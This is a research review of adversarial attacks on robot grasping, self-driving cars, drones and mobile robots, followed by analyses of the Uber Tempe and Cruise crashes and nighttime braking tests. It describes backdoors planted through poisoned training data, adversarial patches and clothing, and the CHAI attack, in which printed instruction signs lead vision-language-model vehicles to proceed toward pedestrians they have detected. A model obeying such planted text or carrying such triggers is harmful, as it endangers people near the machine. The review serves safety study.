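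Li ran 100 grasps per method in moderately cluttered scenes with a hand in the way. With no attacker and no filter, the hand collision rate was 62%. Setting the hand's score to zero reduced it only to 58%, because the object beside the hand was still a target and an open gripper needs space on either side of whatever it picks up. In denser scenes with more than one hand, Li also blocked a fixed margin around each hand, which gave a collision rate of 50.7%. A margin that faded with distance gave 36.7%. Wider margins might have lowered the rate further, but they also rule out more of the objects the robot is supposed to pick up.

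Using an adversarial patch as protection gave the best results. Li's software digitally pastes a high-scoring pattern over the hand in each camera image, which lowers the scores of nearby objects, and then sets the hand's own score to zero. Collisions fell to 16% in the moderately cluttered scenes and 13.3% in the denser ones. The patch steered the network away from the nearby object in 93.3% of trials when the hand touched it, but in only 47.6% when the hand was 1 cm away. *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cameras that also record depth. In 23 of 25 attempts, the robot arm turned away when a hand approached the target, came back when the hand left and turned away again when the hand returned.

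All these filters depend on another learned model to find the hand in the image. If an attacker caused that model to miss the hand, the filter would not protect it, and neither project describes a test of this. Protecting the hand would be even harder with the card picker, because the hand is holding the target, and a margin of a few centimetres might stop the arm from taking the card at all.

Li's 62% also shows why Jia and colleagues needed trials without a patch. Some robots reach dangerously close to hands with nobody attacking them.

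### Later attacks on grasping and handover

None of the later attacks below closed a gripper on a person. The closest is another experiment in Li's thesis, which planted a backdoor in a grasp network by altering part of its training data. The network then gave its highest score to a chosen marker whenever one came into view.

On a real xArm 5, the robot grasped the marker in 68.5% of 200 attempts when one other object was present and in 81.5% of 200 in heavy clutter. Without the marker, the robot used the same networks to grasp ordinary objects in 92.5% and 69.5% of attempts, respectively, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Li placed the marker by hand and pulled the hand away before the robot arrived, so the experiment shows that the arm goes wherever the marker is, which would include a marker on someone's hand, but it doesn't show the arm gripping a hand. In a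 further test, the marker was a smartwatch, which someone near a robot might already be wearing. The network chose it in 95.5% of attempts, but Li reports only the network's choices for this test, not the robot's grasps.

The most relevant work on handover is *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It criticizes many studies for treating any failed task as a safety problem, even if the robot merely stalls. Its own criteria come from ISO/TS 15066, the specification behind the separation formula. In one group of scenes, a robot uses a knife or another hazardous tool near a person. In another, it moves heavy or hot objects close to someone, for example when handing over a cup of hot tea. An attack on the tea task succeeds if the cup moves too fast or the gripper lets go too early. A third group covers collisions with objects, with no person nearby.

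The attacker digitally alters the robot's camera images, for instance while they travel to a remote server. A separate model uses each image to generate a small change to the robot's next movement that would bring the robot closer to breaking the chosen rule. The attack then adjusts the image until the robot's policy produces that movement. Averaged over two policies, the attack broke the rule in 52% of cases with hazardous tools, 67% with heavy or hot objects and 50% with collisions. The benchmark is simulated, although the team also ran experiments on a physical robot. Breaking a speed limit near a simulated person is a much better measure of danger than task failure, though it isn't an injury. Because the attack works directly on the movement, it doesn't need to change how the policy represents the person.

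Attacks have made real robot arms let go of objects too early, though with nobody underneath. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used ordinary workplace objects as triggers and altered only five of the demonstrations the robot learned from. When a trigger was present, the arm dropped a roll of solder wire or a screw while lifting it. The attack worked in up to ten of ten attempts on an xArm 6. If the arm were holding a full cup or a heavy part, the same behaviour could hurt someone.

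Other attacks change which object the robot mishandles. In *Robot Collapse* (2024), a backdoor tested on a real UR3e arm can swap the objects named in an instruction. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a printed patch that disrupts the robot's handling of whichever object it is placed under. The attacker can switch targets by moving the patch under another object, without optimising it again. The attack worked on five robot policies and transferred to models whose internals the attacker could not see. The patch is meant to make the task fail, not to direct the gripper at something else.

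*AdvGrasp* (2025) changes an object's shape to make it harder to lift and hold steady, rather than targeting a camera. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier attacks on grasping also mostly made grasps weaker or less stable.

Research on handover safety has developed largely separately from research on attacks on robot policies. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* covers the two in different sections. It discusses handover safety under ordinary interaction with people, with studies of grip force, trust and how a robot can tell that someone is offering it an object.

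Shared workspaces offer a more direct test of whether a robot will touch a person its detector no longer labels as a person. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes a speed and separation monitoring system that uses a learned detector to find and track the people around an industrial arm. If an attack hid the nearest person from the detector, the arm would presumably keep its normal speed. None of the attacks above was tried on a system like this.

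### Newer detectors and newer arms

Jia and colleagues optimised their patterns on the detector they attacked, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Some newer detectors resisted adversarial patterns better in the clothing tests, but those patterns had been optimised on other models. The tests therefore give little evidence of whether patterns optimised directly on a newer detector would fool it. An attacker without access to the detector's parameters would probably do worse than 5 out of 20.

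*Beyond the Patch* (2026) reports that flat patches lose much of their effect on wrist-mounted cameras, because the view changes whenever the arm moves. The card picker had a wrist-mounted camera, but its task suited a flat patch unusually well because the card faced the gripper and the arm waited for a steady view. An arm that reaches into a bin from changing angles would be a harder target for the same patch. A solid object avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues' patterned sphere reduced task success by 16.2 to 21.3 points when it was visible from the wrist cameras, compared with 11.8 to 14.9 points from the camera above.

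Many newer arms use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, with no detector between the camera and the gripper. These arms don't need a detected position to hold still for 2 seconds before the gripper closes, a requirement that probably stopped some of Jia and colleagues' patches. But they also lack the detector, which was a simple target, so an attacker would have to steer the model through the whole reach and grip.

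## Attacks tested on complete driving, navigation and drone systems

Cars, drones and mobile robots keep checking new images as they move, unlike the card-picking arm, which switched off its detector before gripping. Each new image is another chance to detect a person. Researchers study this with closed-loop tests, in which the perception output controls the machine and the machine's motion changes what its cameras record next. Most of these tests run in simulators because a successful attack on a real car could kill someone.

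### Why a car still stopped for signs its detector kept missing

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether single-frame errors matter to a whole vehicle. The team tested three published hiding attacks on four stop-sign detectors, in five pairings. One of the attacks, RP2, is closely related to the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The team printed the attacked signs at full size, filmed them along a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then ran a simulated car whose software dropped stop-sign detections at random at the measured rates. The car had a Kalman filter for tracking, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

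The attacks succeeded in about 45% of frames on average, but at 25, 30 and 35 mph the car still stopped for every attacked sign in the conditions where it reliably stopped for a clean one.

The distances at which the misses happened explain much of this. For RP2 on YOLOv2, the detector missed the following shares of frames:

| Distance to sign | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed |
|---|---:|---:|
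| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m | 100% | 100% |
| **Average of all nine distance bands** | **66.4%** | **71.2%** |

The published success rate for this attack is 71.2%, but a clean sign would score 66.4% on the same measure because YOLOv2 could not detect the sign beyond 20 m. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. The attack on YOLOv5 had more effect, as the model missed the attacked sign in 41.0% of frames and the clean sign in 26.0%.

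Tracking compensated for most of the remaining errors. With Apollo's settings, a tracker starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it only after six consecutive misses. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop. Under one of the attacks, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames at distances of 15 to 20 m. If misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is $0.096^6$, which is less than one in a million. The car therefore still had a track of the sign when it had to brake.

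The simulation dropped each detection at random, so the misses were independent. Real misses tend to come several in a row, so the test may underestimate the effect of the original attacks.

The result also depended on how hard the car could brake. From 35 mph, the stopping distance $v^2/2a$ is about 20 m at 6 m/s² and 36 m at 3.4 m/s². At 6 m/s², the original attack on YOLOv5 never made the car run the stop sign. At 3.4 m/s², the car ran it in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50% with Autoware's, which delete a track one frame sooner. YOLOv5's limited range probably contributed, since at about 36 m it missed even an unaltered sign in three quarters of frames.

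Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop. At 35 mph, the new version hid the sign from YOLOv5 in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs. The tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track, which it would almost never get at that rate. At 25 mph, however, the car decides between 10 and 15 m, where the redesigned attack hid the sign in only 4% of frames, and the car always stopped. A further change to the pattern produced one violation in ten runs.

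### When the hidden object is a pedestrian

The same team repeated the test with the 2020 adversarial T-shirt, digitally placing its pattern on a pedestrian in real video. Averaged over three detectors and three speeds, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. The finding that older attacks had no effect on the vehicle therefore applies to stop signs but not to people.

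Collisions again became more common as speed rose. With YOLOv5 and the original pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in none of ten runs at 25 mph, one at 30 mph and six at 35 mph. A faster car had to detect the pedestrian from farther away, where the pattern worked better. The pattern hid its wearer in 17.1% of frames at 10 to 15 m and 72.0% at 25 to 30 m.

The car relied on camera detections alone. With YOLOv2, it hit the person wearing the pattern every time at 30 and 35 mph. Some of those collisions might have happened without the pattern, because the comparison has no runs with ordinary clothing and YOLOv2 handled distant stop signs poorly.

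For a slow robot, the distances that matter are much shorter. The mobile robot in the earlier replanning example, moving at 1.5 m/s, could stop within about 0.6 m, so it would still have enough room to brake if a pattern stopped working 3 m away. Results at driving distances are a poor guide to whether a pattern still works at such short range.

In *Driving into Danger* (2023), Wang, Kuang and colleagues had already used a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes to attack Transfuser, a driving agent that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. They tested the attack in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. The pattern was meant to make the car speed up until it hit the stationary pedestrian. As in the attacks on VLA models, the aim was to change the machine's movement, regardless of how the model identified the person.

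Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) object in *Dynamic Deception* that this pedestrian stood in the middle of the road facing the car, which gave the camera an unusually large and steady view of the pattern. This is a fair criticism of the attack's practicality, but it matters less for safety, because the car has to stop for a person standing in the road. The result may not hold for someone crossing the road, however, because they would turn the pattern away from the camera.

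### When other software overrules the model

Many driving agents contain rules or controllers that can change what the learned model proposes. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how much these help against attacks. They put patches in the simulated environment of three CARLA agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without altering the agents' code. The attacker knew the parameters of each agent's vision model but had no access to the rest of its software. The tests did not include pedestrians.

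Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. One of them, TCP, stopped in each of three repeated trials. A patch of random noise had no effect, and a patch optimised without correcting for the simulator's lighting also failed. To keep the colours stable, the team switched off realistic lighting on the patch itself, which made the test easier for the attacker than a real road would be.

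Steering attacks failed. The patch made TCP's model plan a path to the left, but a GPS-based rule compared the plan with the route and corrected it. When the researchers disabled that rule, the car left its lane. NEAT steered normally even with its rule disabled, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands. The team calculated from the routes alone that steering attacks on TCP were impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

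These rules work because GPS independently shows where the car should be heading. GPS cannot show whether someone is standing in the road, so a rule of this kind would not correct a model that had missed a pedestrian. A second sensor could, but only if the software lets its readings override the camera's. Wong and colleagues list Transfuser among the agents that use lidar as well as cameras, and it was still the target of the clothing attack above. When a learned model combines data from the two sensors, a correct lidar reading is not guaranteed to affect the result.

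*AD2* (2026) reports further closed-loop attacks on Transfuser and on InterFuser, another agent that combines cameras and lidar. In the worst case, the attacks cut the driving score by 99%. The score combines route completion with several kinds of infraction, so a drop that large could reflect anything from a car that does not move to one that hits people.

The choice of scene can also change the result. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch on four driving planners using recorded drives. The patch succeeded against all four on one selected drive, but across all the drives it had little effect on GTRS-Dense, whose collision rate stayed at or below 3.7%. On the selected drive, a random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate. A success rate that does not count collisions can therefore be as misleading for a complete system as for a single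 model.

### Pedestrians reported as stop signs

*Dynamic Deception* comes closest so far to testing a relabelling attack on people in a complete driving system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues wanted a car to respond to pedestrians as if they were a stop sign. They hid an adversarial pattern in a picture of a red camellia, a flower whose colour and outline resemble a stop sign, and put the picture on the T-shirts of pedestrians in the CARLA simulator.

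The car ran Simlingo, an agent that uses a language model to interpret camera images and choose driving actions. Of the 27 agents the team checked, only Simlingo reliably stopped at stop signs. The team optimised the pattern on YOLOv5 without access to Simlingo, so the attack depended on the pattern transferring from one model to the other. YOLOv5 detected a stop sign in 32.57% of cases with the patterned flower, compared with 0.66% with the plain flower.

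The team ran the test at one junction after removing its real stop sign. They counted a run as a success only if the car came to a complete stop while Simlingo was reporting a stop sign. A single pedestrian never caused this in ten runs standing and ten runs walking, because the shirt was too small. The attack worked when the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the flower was as large as a real stop sign.

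They then split the picture between two pedestrians, who stood so that the halves lined up in the camera's view. Two people standing still also caused no stops. When the pair walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, the results were:

| Clothing of the two walking pedestrians | Stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports per run | Pedestrian reports per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No picture | 1 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
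| Plain flower, both halves | 3 | 23.0 | 0.9 |
| Adversarial flower, left half only | 3 | 18.2 | 2.6 |
| Adversarial flower, right half only | 2 | 20.2 | 7.1 |
| Adversarial flower, both halves | 5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |

The researchers tested the differences in reports for statistical significance but not the differences in stops. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for five stops against one with unpatterned clothing, and about 0.65 for five against three with the plain flower. Ten runs per condition are far too few to tell these conditions apart. If the true stop rates were 50% and 30%, a reliable comparison would need roughly 100 runs of each.

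The evidence for an effect of movement is stronger. The car stopped five times when the two pedestrians were walking and never when the same two stood still, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03. Over all seven clothing conditions, it stopped in 19 of 70 runs with the pair walking and in none of 70 with the pair standing. According to the team, walking kept the picture in view for longer, so the car had slowed down before it reached the junction.

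The adversarial pattern did not do better in Simlingo's reports either. With the plain flower, Simlingo reported slightly more stop signs and fewer pedestrians. The hidden pattern clearly affected YOLOv5, but Simlingo may have been responding mostly to a large red shape at a junction where it already tended to report stop signs. It reported six per run there even with no pedestrians present. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues acknowledge that someone could cause the error by accident with an ordinary flower print.

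It is also unclear whether Simlingo relabelled the pedestrians or stopped mentioning them, because the counts come from the language model's output in each frame, not from labelled boxes. Fewer pedestrian reports and more stop-sign reports could mean that the model mistook the two people for a sign, or that it registered both the people and a sign but mentioned only what seemed to matter most for driving.

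Stopping for an imaginary sign might cause a rear-end collision, but it does not endanger the pedestrians. The fall in pedestrian reports could be more serious, because a car that no longer registers the people beside it might drive off again as they step into the road. In the experiment, the pedestrians always stopped before reaching the road, so the runs did not test how the car would respond if they stepped out.

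### A drone drawn away from the person it was following

The physical evidence for drones comes from a small quadcopter that follows a person. Its vision model, PULP-Frontnet, estimates where the person is and which way they are facing, and the drone moves to keep them in the centre of its view. The model outputs no class label, so an attacker only needs to change the estimated position, which makes this a mislocation attack.

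In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting a patch on a second drone, which could hold it in front of the victim's camera. They tested the idea on recorded images and expected it to eventually give the attacker full control of the victim's movements. A few months later, in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) tried it in real flights, with white-box knowledge of the victim's model. The attacking drone carried two printed patches and turned to show whichever one would push the victim in the desired direction.

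The goal was to move the victim from side to side along a smooth curve, up to half a metre either way. Its average distance from that curve was:

- 0.57 m when it followed a person and no attacker was present
- 0.47 m when only the attacker was present
- 0.34 m when both were present

These figures are weaker evidence than they may look, because the errors are about as large as the intended movement and each varied by more than 0.2 m. In the second half of the last flight, the drone responded to the person again, and the researchers attribute part of the low error to where that person happened to walk. They also say air drag on the patch kept the attacking drone slow. The recorded flights show the patch distracting the drone from the person, but control was partial and temporary.

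Losing the person would matter most for a drone that escorts or searches for someone. For a drone flying near people, an error in estimated distance would be more dangerous than the sideways errors tested here. If the model overestimated the distance to a person, a drone programmed to keep a set distance would fly towards them. The flights did not test this because the attacker's target path kept the forward distance fixed.

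### Written signs that act as commands

Some newer robots and vehicles use a large vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image and read text in it. This allows a simpler attack, in which someone holds up a sign with an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose short phrases, then searched for wording and colours that worked across many views. The attacker could query the target model but had no access to its parameters.

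The paper reports attack success rates of 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land, 81.8% for the driving system DriveLM, up to 95.5% for the drone tracker CloudTrack, and 87% or more for a small robotic vehicle. However, its detailed results for CloudTrack reach only 92.5%, and it does not explain the difference. The robotic-vehicle rates of 87% or more all come from GPT-4o, and the other model tested, InternVL, followed the signs less often. The table gives results on images the team had not used to design the signs, with photographs from the robot's camera in the last row.

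| System and attacker's aim | GPT-4o: no sign / sign | InternVL: no sign / sign | People in the scene |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Drone: land on the unsafe roof | 0% / 71.4% | 21.9% / 52.2% | Simulated crowd on the roof |
| DriveLM: choose the attacker's driving action | 2.1% / 81.9% | 33.1% / 51.3% | Pedestrians in some street images |
| CloudTrack: accept the wrong car as a police car | 0% / 91.0% | 15.0% / 66.5% | Not the target |
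| Robotic vehicle: proceed towards an obstacle | 4.3% / 87.8–92.5% | 17.4% / 42.1–54.3% | None |

InternVL made the choice the attacker wanted in 51.3% of the DriveLM cases with the sign and in a third of them without it, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

Most of these figures count the model's answers to separate images, and no vehicle acted on those answers. The exception is a closed-loop landing test in a flight simulator, where the drone chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign diverted it to the debris in 92% of runs. No people were on either roof. For the robotic vehicle, the team put a second vehicle in its path and printed the signs on paper. They took photographs with the first vehicle's camera in different positions and lighting, then scored the model's commands. The robotic vehicle's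 rates therefore measure unsafe commands, and the paper gives no count of collisions.

In one driving scene with pedestrians on a crossing and a sign with an instruction to proceed, DriveLM correctly stopped. When Burbano and colleagues changed only the sign's colours, it chose to proceed while the pedestrians were still crossing. In another scene, DriveLM first chose to brake because of the pedestrians, but when shown a sign with an instruction to turn left, it chose to turn, even though people were crossing there too.

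The model seems to have detected the people correctly but followed the text anyway. Burbano and colleagues report that it still identified pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals as part of its reasoning. The robotic vehicle test was a clearer example, although it involved an obstacle instead of a person. GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

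A model's written explanation may leave out what actually determined its decision. DriveLM can be checked more directly because it answers separate questions about the scene before choosing an action. If it still answers "is there a pedestrian?" correctly with the sign in view but its action changes, the error is in the decision rather than in perception. Repeating this comparison across many scenes would show how often each kind of error occurs.

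A system that detects a person in its path and drives on anyway needs a rule that gives detected people priority over any instruction it reads. A more robust person detector would not prevent this kind of collision.

Adversarial patches worked less well than readable signs in the landing task. The team optimised a patch against LLaVA, a third vision-language model whose parameters they could access. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is inexact because the signs and patches were tested on different models. Still, a readable sign that works without access to the model is a more practical threat to this kind of robot than a patch covering most of its view.

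### Mobile robots that search, plan routes and avoid obstacles

Indoor robots often have to search for objects, which gives them many chances to recover from an error. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) put patches on household objects that a simulated robot had been told to find. The robot's average success rate across six kinds of object fell from 94.85% to 72.46%. The attacker knew the detector's parameters, and none of the targets was a person.

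An attack that fools the detector can have much less effect on the robot's performance. The detector missed the television from 98.35% of viewpoints with the patch on it, compared with 19.01% without the patch, but the robot still found it in 60% of attempts. A robot passes through many viewpoints while exploring, and a few good ones may be enough. The patch on the bed did not lower the success rate, though it made the robot's route less efficient.

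The paper describes 100 test runs for each kind of object, but success rates such as 93.75% cannot come from exactly 100 runs. They fit about 16 runs, so the results for individual objects are rough.

The robot's ability to recover from the patch when searching for a television is weak evidence that it would avoid a person wearing a similar one. A robot that misses the television can look again from the next room, but it must detect a person before it is too close to stop.

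Attacks on route planning have mostly caused delays. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), Szvoren, Liu and colleagues used malicious software to add one false obstacle to a robot's map. The software tried positions along the planned route and chose the one that forced the longest detour. In a simulated warehouse, trips to 23 destinations took an average of 36%, or about 18 seconds, longer. The obstacle appeared in time to affect the robot in 91.3% of runs.

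The team repeated the attack on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, in three small layouts. The delay was about 10 seconds in a tunnel, where the robot had to take a different route, and almost nothing at a simple turn. No people took part in either set of experiments, and the attack bypassed perception by writing directly to the map. The results still help in judging the effects of a false detection. An obstacle that isn't there usually just delays a robot, but it is dangerous for the robot to treat the space where a person is standing as empty.

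Earlier work on obstacle avoidance came closer to that error. Szvoren and colleagues describe an attack in which Clark and colleagues redirected a vehicle by manipulating its ultrasonic collision-avoidance sensors. They also describe how Wu and colleagues made small changes to a robot's surroundings so that its planner chose a path through an obstacle its sensors could not detect, raising collision rates to as much as 90%. This second attack exploits blocked views and the sensors' limited field of view, so it does not require the robot to misclassify anything. A person in such a blind spot would be at risk even if the robot's detector recognised everyone it could see.

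## Road tests and accident investigations where no attacker was involved

None of the attacks on cars, drones and mobile robots described above injured anyone, but self-driving cars have injured and killed pedestrians with no attacker present. In two cases, investigators could read the software's record of what it had detected. These records link particular perception errors to the car's movement, which few attack studies can do.

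### The Tempe crash, label by label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the system's data. The table is based on the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

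| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |
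| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The car never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Its first label for her came from radar and the rest from lidar. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 m from her and travelling at 44 mph.

Because of two design rules, these changing labels led to wrong predictions. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's tracking history, the earlier positions that would have shown someone walking across the road. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The label changed several times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, and each time the system discarded the history it had just collected.

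Under the second rule, the system treated objects labelled "other" as static and ignored them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. The woman was walking towards that path the whole time, so the rule delayed any reaction until she had almost reached it.

The lost history doesn't explain every wrong prediction. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the system to use some tracking history, yet it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The system assumed that vehicles and bicycles typically aim to follow their lane. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their measured speed as long as the label stayed the same. The label "pedestrian" could therefore have led to the right prediction. According to the NTSB, the system never applied that label because its design did not allow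 for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, the woman was partly in the car's lane. The system had changed her label again, so it treated her as static and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so this would have taken the car in front of her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system placed her fully in the car's path and could no longer steer around her.

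### Why the car did not brake

Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber intended this to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision.

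In the Tempe crash, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed slightly before then, mostly because it was already planning to turn right.

The one-second pause probably mattered less than the earlier wrong predictions. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Under limits of this kind, a car needs a stopping distance of

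$$d = vT - \frac{jT^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}jT^2\right)^2}{2a}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{j}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ is the braking limit, $j$ is the limit on how fast braking builds up, and $T$ is the time to reach full braking. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), $T$ is 1.4 seconds and the stopping distance is about 42 m. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, so a correct prediction then would have been just early enough for it to stop in time.

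The car was about 22 m away when the pause began, 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. It also removed the pause, let the car brake even when braking could only soften the collision, and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. By the same calculation, these braking changes would have lowered the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show how the change would work at the speed of the Tempe crash.

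Uber also began leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on during automated driving. It had previously disabled that system, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. When Uber ran revised software on the recorded sensor data, the software correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The revision included other changes, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history.

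The labels were also only part of the cause. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

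An attacker facing this system would not have needed to make a person look like one particular object for several seconds, because a label that kept changing did similar damage. Making the label keep changing is probably easier than the relabelling attacks described earlier, but the crash doesn't show whether an attacker could do it on purpose. Software that keeps an object's history would also be much less sensitive to such changes.

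### Cruise: a lost label and a wrong position

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, throwing her into the lane of a driverless car. The driverless car, which belonged to General Motors' majority-owned company Cruise, then hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and filed a redacted version of Exponent's findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

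Unlike Uber's system, the Cruise car recognised the woman as a pedestrian. It began tracking her 38.3 seconds before it hit her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it still accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. Its software had predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but did not consider what would happen if two other road users hit each other.

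The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within a second of that first collision, the Cruise car's classification and tracking of her became intermittent, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. It still braked because it detected something in the space ahead. Koopman explains that the software treated an unclassified obstacle as a possible vulnerable road user. Uber's software, by contrast, had predicted that an unknown object would stay still.

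The car started braking 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the woman. She landed in its lane at that same moment, so even a perfect detector would have had no time to process the image.

If the car had reacted to the first collision, it would have had about 2.1 more seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. Koopman argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. The unredacted parts of the analysis do not show how much the intermittent label delayed the braking.

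The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found that the loss of the pedestrian label played no part in this, because after a collision the software responded to a pedestrian in the same way as to any other non-vehicle object.

The main error was in the software's estimate of the woman's position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The tracking data placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

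The car stopped because the woman's body was obstructing a wheel and the wheel sensors detected a mismatch in rotation. It never identified her, although her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

The dragging is therefore an accidental counterpart to a mislocation attack. Labelling the woman correctly in every frame would not have prevented the dragging if the software had still placed her beside the car. The dragging also involved a map error and a rule that allowed the car to move after hitting someone, and an attacker would not need to create either.

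Press accounts of the crash were wrong in two ways. Early articles blamed the Cruise car for the original collision and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise then showed journalists a video that left out the dragging, and did not correct its account after learning about the dragging. Cruise commissioned the Exponent analysis and the accompanying legal investigation, and Koopman recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible. Still, the finding about the label does not obviously help Cruise, since it replaces one software error with two others. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles and says it updated their software.

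### Reflective clothing on the test track

Both crashes happened at night, and each involved an unusual sequence of events. Track tests can repeat a simpler situation many times, with a mannequin instead of a person. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). A human drove each SUV at 25 mph towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark, and automatic emergency braking was supposed to prevent the collision.

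The researchers varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothes. They made up to three runs in each condition, with the mannequin crossing from either side, and stopped early when a car's results were clear and consistent. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 runs, but the rate varied widely between cars. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53 (2%).

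The most striking failures involved reflective strips, 3 cm wide, on the limbs and joints of black clothing. Such strips help human drivers recognise the movement of a person. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at all when the mannequin wore them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reductions with low-beam headlights:

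| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
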